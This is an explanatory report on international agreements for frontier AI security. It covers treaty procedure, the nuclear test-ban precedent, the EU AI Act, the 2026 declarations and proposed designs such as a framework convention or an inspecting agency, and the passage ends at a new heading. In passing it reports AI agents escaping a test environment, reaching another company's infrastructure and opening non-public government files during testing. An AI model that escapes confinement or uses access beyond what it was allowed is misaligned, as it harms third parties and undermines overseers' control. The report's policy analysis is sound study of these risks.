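# International agreements on security standards for frontier AI

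## What an international agreement on frontier AI security is

An international agreement on frontier AI security commits governments to common rules for protecting, testing, reporting on and giving access to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Which models count as "frontier" changes as new ones come out. By early December 2026, governments had endorsed many joint statements on frontier AI security, but no treaty specific to it was in force. Proposals for one exist, including Singapore's at the United Nations in September (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

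### Why the risks cross borders

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. A developer cannot recall weights once they have left its control, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. Their theft from a company in California is a problem for every government whose hospitals or power grid the thief might attack.

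Weights are also close to unreadable. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, no one can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. An inspector therefore can't confirm that a model is harmless by reading its weights, and someone has to test it instead.

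A person in one country can misuse a model that a company runs in another without stealing it. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed to systems that could already reinvent dangerous chemicals and search software for vulnerabilities. They concluded that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even within a state's own territory, because foreign products and the effects of foreign accidents cross its borders.

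Agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools and network connections. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Both events happened during testing, before any customer had the systems, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered them.

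### Four kinds of standard

An agreement first has to settle which models it covers. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) pose "systemic risk". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found lower thresholds in most of them, down to 10²¹. Computation is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. The alternative is a capability threshold, a tested level of ability above which a rule applies. This is more closely tied to the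 danger, but its reliability depends on the quality of the tests.

Once a model is in scope, the rules themselves fall into four groups.

Security standards protect a model's weights and the data centres that hold them. For example, Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty to require an outside audit of the developer's information security for models above its compute threshold.

Evaluation standards deal with testing. In many of the reviewed proposals, test results determine whether a developer may train a model further or release it. A treaty might forbid release until an AI security institute (a state body that tests advanced models, called a safety institute in some countries) has measured how much the model helps with a cyberattack. These tests do not certify that a model is safe, and the UK institute has said that evaluations cannot currently give confident assurance of safety.

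Incident-reporting standards require developers and governments to tell others when something goes wrong. For instance, a treaty could give a government a fixed number of hours to warn another government after an AI agent enters a system in that government's country without permission.

Access standards determine who may use a model or the chips that run it. For example, a developer might have to verify a customer's identity before unlocking advanced hacking capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this in their own programmes, each with its own criteria. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic had no way to verify nationality in real time, according to Biometric Update, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

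All four kinds of duty raise the problem of verification, the means by which states in an agreement detect whether others keep the rules. Scholefield and colleagues give this as one reason for acting internationally, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global and no single government can see all of it.

### How states make a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, whatever its title. This paraphrases the definition in Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which UNIDO's *Vienna Convention on law of treaties* (2010) reproduces. A "protocol" or an "accord" can therefore be a treaty, and a document with a grand title may have no legal force.

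The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, illustrates the steps well, partly because it has not completed the last one.

Negotiation comes first. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *History of the Treaty* dates the start of substantive talks to January 1994, in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body. The chairman presented a final draft in June 1996. India refused to join a consensus on it, so Australia took the identical text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September.

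Next, governments sign. A signature shows that a government supports the text, but if the treaty calls for ratification, the state consents to be bound only when it ratifies. To ratify, each country follows its own constitutional procedure, often a vote in parliament, and then deposits a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. Tonga did this at UN headquarters in New York on 7 July 2026 and became the 179th state to ratify the test ban, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a press release from CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty.

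The last step is entry into force, when a treaty's duties become binding. Each treaty sets its own condition for this. A state is a party to a treaty only once the treaty is in force for that state. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 179 ratifications but no parties in this strict sense, because it has not entered into force.

Negotiators also have to decide how much to put into the first treaty. A framework convention sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later treaties, called protocols. This approach is appealing for AI because technical details in the first treaty would quickly go out of date. However, a state can join the framework and decline the protocols.

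Other articles govern how parties make decisions, amend the treaty and leave it. Some decisions may need a qualified majority, which is a required share of votes larger than half. The test-ban treaty, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), requires its conference of parties to seek consensus on matters of substance and, if that fails after a 24-hour delay, to decide by two thirds of those voting. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment binds parties unless they object in time. A withdrawal clause sets when and how a party may leave, usually after a notice period between announcing withdrawal and being free of the treaty.

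### The rule that stopped the test ban

Under Article XIV, the test ban treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. Negotiators listed the countries that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with power or research reactors. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* describes the result as a list of the states that had nuclear weapons or might be able to build them.

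Thirty-five of the 44 states whose ratification the test ban treaty requires have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) covers the other nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to Kommersant to match the American position. Any one of the nine can indefinitely keep the treaty from entering into force for everyone else.

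India saw the problem at the time and called the entry-into-force rule unprecedented in multilateral practice. If the treaty is not in force after three years, the states that have ratified it may hold conferences on how to speed up the process, and they have done so since 1999. But a conference can only agree, by consensus, on ways to encourage ratification, and Article XIV gives it no power to waive the list.

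The test ban treaty has never bound anyone, but it has not been a complete failure. The organisation behind it runs a worldwide monitoring network, which had 307 certified facilities by September 2025. Nuclear testing has also nearly stopped. According to the organisation's head, cited in the Korea Times, there have been more than 2,000 tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. It is hard to say how much of that restraint the treaty caused.

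The ratifying states say that the full verification system, which includes on-site inspections, still cannot operate until the treaty enters into force. For now, restraint depends on voluntary promises, which their declaration says lack the "same permanent and legally binding effect" as entry into force (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). In late 2025, the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

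The rule was sensible because a test ban without the nuclear powers would mostly have bound countries that were never going to test, and no nuclear power wanted to give up testing while a rival could continue. A treaty on frontier AI would face the same choice with fewer players, since the United States and China lead the field. Requiring both to ratify before it takes effect would let either block it forever, while requiring neither might let it take effect without the governments whose companies it most needs to reach. The Vienna Convention took the second approach. States signed it in 1969 and it entered into force in 1980, according to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, and the United States has still not ratified it.

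### The two American routes

Because many frontier developers are American, US procedure has an outsized effect on what any agreement can be. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for Congress, describes two ways for the United States to enter a binding agreement.

One way for the United States to join an agreement is the treaty procedure in the Constitution. The executive branch negotiates and signs, the Senate consents by a two-thirds majority, and the President then ratifies. The Senate can attach conditions, which the President must accept in order to ratify. A two-thirds majority is very hard to reach in a divided chamber, since it takes 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature, but the Senate voted it down in 1999. It is one of only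 22 treaties the Senate has voted down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The low number is weak evidence that consent is easy to get, because a President who expects to lose can decline to push for a vote, as later Presidents did with this treaty.

The President can also conclude an international agreement as an executive agreement, without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. According to Emory Libraries, presidents use executive agreements more often than the treaty procedure. One type, the congressional-executive agreement, is approved by both houses of Congress through ordinary legislation. American lawyers use the word "treaty" only for agreements that went through the Senate procedure, but under international law executive agreements are treaties too, and both kinds bind the United States.

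Neither route guarantees that an agreement will bind private companies. Many agreements are not "self-executing", so courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The United States could therefore be obliged to other countries to have its AI developers report incidents, even though no American court could make them do so. Congress can also override an agreement domestically with a later law, but the United States would then be in breach of its international obligation, as the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains.

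### Declarations and agreements between regulators

Most of what governments have so far agreed on frontier AI takes the weaker form of a declaration, a joint political statement that creates no legal duty. A typical example is a French-led text of 9 November 2026, in which governments and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft support shared risk assessments and "early warning systems" for serious incidents. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. The presence of companies is also a sign that the text is not a treaty, because the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as an agreement between states.

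Opinions differ on whether such texts accomplish anything. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had no objection to the contents, but that they would never work without regulators to follow up. Mulligan views non-binding documents in general more favorably, writing that they can carry real moral and political pressure to comply. The test moratoria are some evidence for that view, but they also show how quickly a government can threaten to abandon a commitment.

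Agreements between regulators are a third category. Two AI security institutes might agree to share test methods, or go further and adopt mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test results or certificates. Officials can often arrange this quickly and without a parliamentary vote. However, Mulligan notes that non-binding instruments leave existing legal authority unchanged, so an institute with no right under domestic law to enter a developer's premises does not gain one by signing a memorandum with a foreign counterpart.

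### The central difficulty

Every state benefits when others are careful with frontier AI, but may put itself at a disadvantage by being careful too. Suppose one country makes its developers delay a model for three months of testing. Everyone benefits from the lower risk of an accident, but only that country loses the time, and a rival that skips the tests benefits without the delay. After states sign an agreement, each may still be tempted to defect, which means breaking the agreement, openly or secretly, to gain an advantage.

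The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether, in a coordinated slowdown, Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, thinks neither the United States nor China will accept an agreement for now. It argues that the United States has no incentive to accept limits from abroad, because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. The claim about the United States seems too strong. Its domestic law does nothing about a model trained in China, and an American government worried about Chinese models would have something to gain from a treaty.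 The objection about China is harder to get around, because a treaty that nobody can check offers little protection against violations.

In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of his *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager (2026) also sees little hope at present of a binding US–China treaty on the pace of development, since each government seems to believe it must outpace the other. He instead proposes a dedicated international body to set standards. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that only political will is missing, and challenges the claim that the United States must race because it could never tell whether China had slowed down too.

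## What governments have signed so far

Of the instruments in the table, the European Union's AI Act is law that companies already have to obey. A Council of Europe treaty could become law but is still waiting for ratifications, and the rest are political promises.

| Instrument | Date | Who signed | Legal force | Who monitors it | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Declaration | Nobody | Russia |
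| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open since 5 September 2024 | 20 countries and the EU; only the EU has ratified | Treaty, not in force | A conference of the parties, once in force | China, India, Russia |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, including China | Declaration | Nobody | US, UK |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | EU law in 27 member states | Binding | European Commission | Every government outside the EU |
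| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the EU | Declaration | Nobody | US, China, UK, France |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | The US President and six companies | Voluntary | Company boards and outside auditors | Every other government |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies in the Dutch list | Declaration | Nobody | US, China, Google, Meta |
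| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | The US and nine partners | Declaration | No body reported | China, the EU |

### A treaty short of ratifications

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" as signatories, but France, Germany and Italy have not signed for themselves, so this is accurate only if the EU's signature counts for them.

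The convention enters into force about three months after the fifth ratification, provided that at least three of the five come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the next four must come from countries such as Norway or Switzerland. This rule is far easier to satisfy than the test ban's, which requires ratification by 44 named states. No single government can block the convention, so it could enter into force without the United States. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members, but more than two years after the opening ceremony, no individual country had ratified.

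The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess the risks AI systems pose to these, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention sets no compute or capability threshold and has no rule on protecting model weights.

Article 3 narrows the convention further by applying its duties in full only to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, so the convention probably adds few new duties for developers in Europe. The United States could ratify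 the convention and still choose its own measures for OpenAI or Anthropic, as long as they fit the convention's purpose.

Under the same article, parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exclusions remove much of what matters for frontier AI, because governments will treat a model that can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon as a national security matter, and the escapes of 2026 happened during testing.

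A conference of the parties would supervise the treaty. Each party would report to it within two years of joining and at intervals after that. The conference can make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. A party can leave by giving about three months' written notice. These terms are normal for a human-rights treaty, where governments mainly police their own conduct, but they would be a weak basis for an agreement in which each side worries that the other is cheating.

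### The rules that already bind developers

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. No government outside the EU has signed it, but any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply, wherever it is based. The Act therefore does part of what a treaty on frontier AI would do, though a treaty would cover more countries.

Article 55 sets the duties for models with systemic risk. Their developers must:

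- test the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, without undue delay;
- keep an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure behind it.

That covers security, evaluation and incident reporting. The article leaves out the question of who may use a model or buy advanced chips.

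These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

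No other instrument in the table carries comparable penalties, but the Act has gaps. It does not cover military or national security uses, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. It is therefore uncertain how far the Act applies to a model that a company runs internally for months. Its duties also do not apply to developers that stay out of the European market.

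Extending the Act to other countries would mean persuading their governments to adopt similar laws or accept a treaty. EU members had transferred lawmaking powers to common institutions before anyone drafted an AI law, and they had a court to settle disputes. The United States and China have no comparable shared institutions, so the Act is better evidence that governments can draft such duties than that rival powers would accept them.

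### Summits and the United Nations

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to work together to identify the risks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies went further than the governments had. They promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

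The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, had a broader subject but produced less agreement. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) describes a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) applies only to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits, so the series leaves out military uses, as the Council of Europe's convention does. A summit in New Delhi in February 2026 ended with another non-binding declaration.

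The United Nations has set up two bodies, and neither can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, created in 2025, reviews the evidence for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting where governments and others discuss policy, first met in July 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. Their participation is a good argument for holding the discussion at the UN, since most of the countries that frontier AI could harm have no developer of their own and no seat at smaller meetings, but it doesn't show that the UN could get the few countries with leading developers to accept limits.

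### The Call for Control

Four texts appeared within two months in the autumn of 2026. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, and several company heads had called for slower development.

The first text was the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September alongside the UN General Assembly. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists the signatories as the EU, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

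The leaders want companies to run mandatory tests before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request is that UN member states explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

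The word "explore" limits what the call does. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the call creates no agency, defines no thresholds and sets up no compulsory testing, so governments would still have to negotiate all three. The signatories can make testing mandatory at home, but most of the leading developers are in countries that did not sign. The call is better read as a list of governments that might join a treaty. One signatory, Singapore, proposed a UN convention later the same month.

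### What the Paris Call promises

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. Official copies of the text list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies, four civil-society groups and six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, but only the Canadian list includes Sakana AI.

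By 23 November, Macron was speaking of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The declaration is open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra governments, though not the missing company.

Even the wording of the call varies between copies. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's copy, lists verification among the matters that need immediate results, as does the Dutch copy. The Canadian copy omits the word, possibly through a clerical error. Treaty negotiators avoid this problem by fixing an authentic text and giving it to a depositary, who also keeps the list of parties. Without an authentic text, a government that disliked verification could cite the version that omits it.

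Developers make the firmest promises. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut down a model under their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers the stage when the incidents of 2026 occurred, which the two binding instruments cover poorly. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository, which would at least let outsiders compare one company's tests with another's.

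Other parts of the text contain loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation where it is appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives outsiders little access today can continue to do so. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which requires very little in a country whose authorities have set none. On serious incidents, they recognise the value of sharing information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they do not agree to report anything. The text acknowledges the danger of people removing safeguards from models, but it contains no specific commitment to protect model weights from theft.

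The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which also notes that the text sets no shared risk limits. Two developers could therefore get the same alarming result on the same test and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking its commitments. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* adds that no international authority can order a halt. Developers have committed to shutdown mechanisms, but each developer alone decides when to use them. Ottawa law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that this approach had not worked before.

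As critics say, nobody can enforce the Paris Call, but it might still be useful if governments later attach consequences to it. In a video message to a summit in Barbados two weeks after the Call, Macron argued that agreeing to the principles should be a condition of access to markets. A country could write such a condition into its own law without waiting for a treaty. However, promises as vague as those on independent evaluation would first have to be made more specific, because a regulator would struggle to prove that anyone had broken them.

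The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, which is a bigger problem than the wording. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussions.

### The two texts Washington signed

The United States was more willing to sign texts from efforts it led. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. An executive order issued the same day told the US government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, so the accord's title refers to AI in general, not only to systems far beyond human ability. The order also called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. Negotiators of any future treaty will have to be careful with this term, because other governments use it for something much narrower.

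Business Standard describes four layers of oversight in the accord:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

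The accord's text is more specific than the Paris Call about who checks whom, and it includes Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris Call. But it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could satisfy it with audits of very different depth. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord also gives other governments no rights, so if an American company ignored it and the company's agents broke into a hospital in Denmark, the Danish government would have no claim under it.

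The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November is an agreement among governments, but it has a different purpose. Its signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could pose significant national security risks, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that technology supply chains depend on. VOA (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains formed in December 2025.

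This is the closest any of the autumn declarations comes to a security standard. The declaration covers software and knowledge as well as goods, so it would seem to include stolen model weights. But the signatories are protecting the technology from outsiders, and the text, as VOA reports it, does not require them to test models or tell other countries about accidents. It also calls for joint action against "economic coercion" and "non-market policies and practices", phrases aimed at China without naming it. Asked about the declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed ideological division and closed groupings in the sector.

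Such a club can move faster than the UN, and its members have practical reasons to keep each other's secrets safe. It could also make a wider agreement harder, because China is unlikely to accept common security rules from a group it believes exists to contain it. The two efforts can coexist for now. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Call for Control, and the United States announced the declaration days before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping at which both sides expected to discuss AI safety.

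None of the four autumn texts was signed by both the United States and China. Instead, the two governments have a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which according to VOA was not yet operational in mid-November.

### What comes next

The UN and the Barbadian government co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026. In his opening speech, Guterres called on states to develop a broader, multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). That would mean late 2027, but by the close of the summit he had softened his request to a call for states to begin discussions.

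The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot manage these alone. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the summit aimed for principles and methods that each state could adapt to its own system, rather than a treaty or binding rules. The result would therefore not necessarily be a framework convention. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said the framework should help each country build its own ways of assessing and managing risk.

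These agreements are modest partly because many countries could not keep a treaty that obliged them to investigate AI incidents within days. According to Gill, high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a global fund for building AI capacity, and WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network already has 27 centres of excellence in five regions.

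Smaller states also want more than the 2026 texts give them. When asked, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country, and that her government should have an "off button" to cut access to the developer's models in an emergency. On liability, the Paris Call only recognises that laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, and it leaves control of its shutdown mechanisms with developers.

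The UN General Assembly is due to discuss the subject in a plenary meeting on 15 December 2026, and the next Global Dialogue is due in May 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so he will not be at the Dialogue as Secretary-General to press for his deadline. He has said he will advise his successor to give particular attention to the control of AI.

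## Designs for a binding agreement

Governments will have many proposals to consider when the UN General Assembly takes up AI on 15 December. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, at the Assembly's September session Türkiye asked for a UN convention, Singapore suggested a framework convention, Britain wanted global principles, and Germany called for mandatory testing and incident reporting. Researchers and AI companies have also published plans. Most plans for a binding agreement follow one of a few designs, which differ in who has to join and in what an international body could make members do.

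### A framework convention with protocols

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar reports that he wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He also said the world might need a new institution to set technical standards, citing as examples the International Telecommunication Union, which manages global telecommunications networks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Of the two, only the IAEA sends inspectors into member states to look for violations, so the proposal leaves open whether the new institution would do the same.

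The best precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed parties to do research and exchange information but did not limit any chemical. In September 1987, the Montreal Protocol required parties to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1999. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. Parties also had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the protocol, which gave those countries a reason to join. Every UN member is now a party to the protocol.

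A framework convention on AI would be open to every state. It would bind governments, which would then have to pass laws applying its rules to their companies. Its main bodies would be a conference of the parties and a small secretariat, and at first the conference could require little beyond regular reports. A first protocol might cover incident reporting, and a second might cover the security of model weights.

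The Montreal Protocol also avoided requiring ratification by named countries, the kind of rule that stopped the test ban. It required at least 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. A similar threshold would be harder to use for AI than it looks, because computing capacity is concentrated in one country. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. A protocol that required ratification by states with two thirds of that capacity could take effect without China, but the United States would be able to block it.

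The climate convention, which Garekar uses to explain what Singapore has in mind, is a less encouraging precedent. States adopted it in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets, followed only in 1997 and did not take effect until 2005. The United States never ratified the protocol. If an AI convention took this long to produce binding rules, the models it was written for would be out of use by the time the rules took effect.

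Defenders of the design can answer that the ozone negotiators took only two and a half years to get from the convention to the protocol, and that governments could negotiate an AI convention and its first protocol together. But ozone was an easier case. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest of them expected to sell the substitutes. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, but none of them has a safer product it would rather sell, so the ozone timetable is probably optimistic for AI.

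### An inspecting agency

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the idea of an IAEA for AI dates to 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could build such an agency in stages.

Under Belfield's plan, each government would first pass laws requiring its own developers to assess risks before a large training run, report on how they use their data centres, and pass independent tests before release. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. It would have a dual role like the IAEA's, promoting research and sharing the benefits of AI while also developing safeguards and checking that countries keep to them.

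The agency would grow out of cooperation between American allies. State institutes would run the first evaluations of frontier models and strengthen their existing network, and the AI summits would develop the safeguards. The agency would start to monitor compliance only after that, and the last phase would be trial audits and inspections of data centres. Belfield expects institutions like this to take years or decades to build.

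An agency of this kind would have less power over states than its reputation suggests. The IAEA's board can find a state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot force the state to comply. The United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council, so neither has to fear a penalty from it. Belfield therefore proposes a separate Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import state-of-the-art chips.

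In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for an international organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and interprets their calls as a warning that events would soon be beyond their control. The IAEA has never had the power to slow down an industry. An AI agency would need that power written into its founding treaty, and the United States would have to accept that foreign officials could delay an American product.

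Some critics think the nuclear comparison is a mistake. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities and verifiable tests, while private companies develop advanced AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world.

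Belfield answers that frontier training is easier to find than this suggests. It needs huge data centres and a steady supply of the newest chips, and only five to ten companies do it. The dual-use nuclear goods that supplier countries control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. This is a good answer as long as training stays that concentrated, but Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make the case much weaker. The answer also works poorly for models that already exist, since a thief with a copy of the weights can run them on far fewer chips than the developer needed to train them.

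The nuclear precedent has another, more important weakness. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, but an AI agency would have to begin with those two countries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose rigorous inspections Belfield also mentions, is a better guide because the chemical weapons treaty applies the same rules to American and Chinese factories as to everyone else's. Both governments have therefore accepted foreign inspectors before, although neither thought that chemical weapons would decide which country led the world.

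### Certifying countries instead of companies

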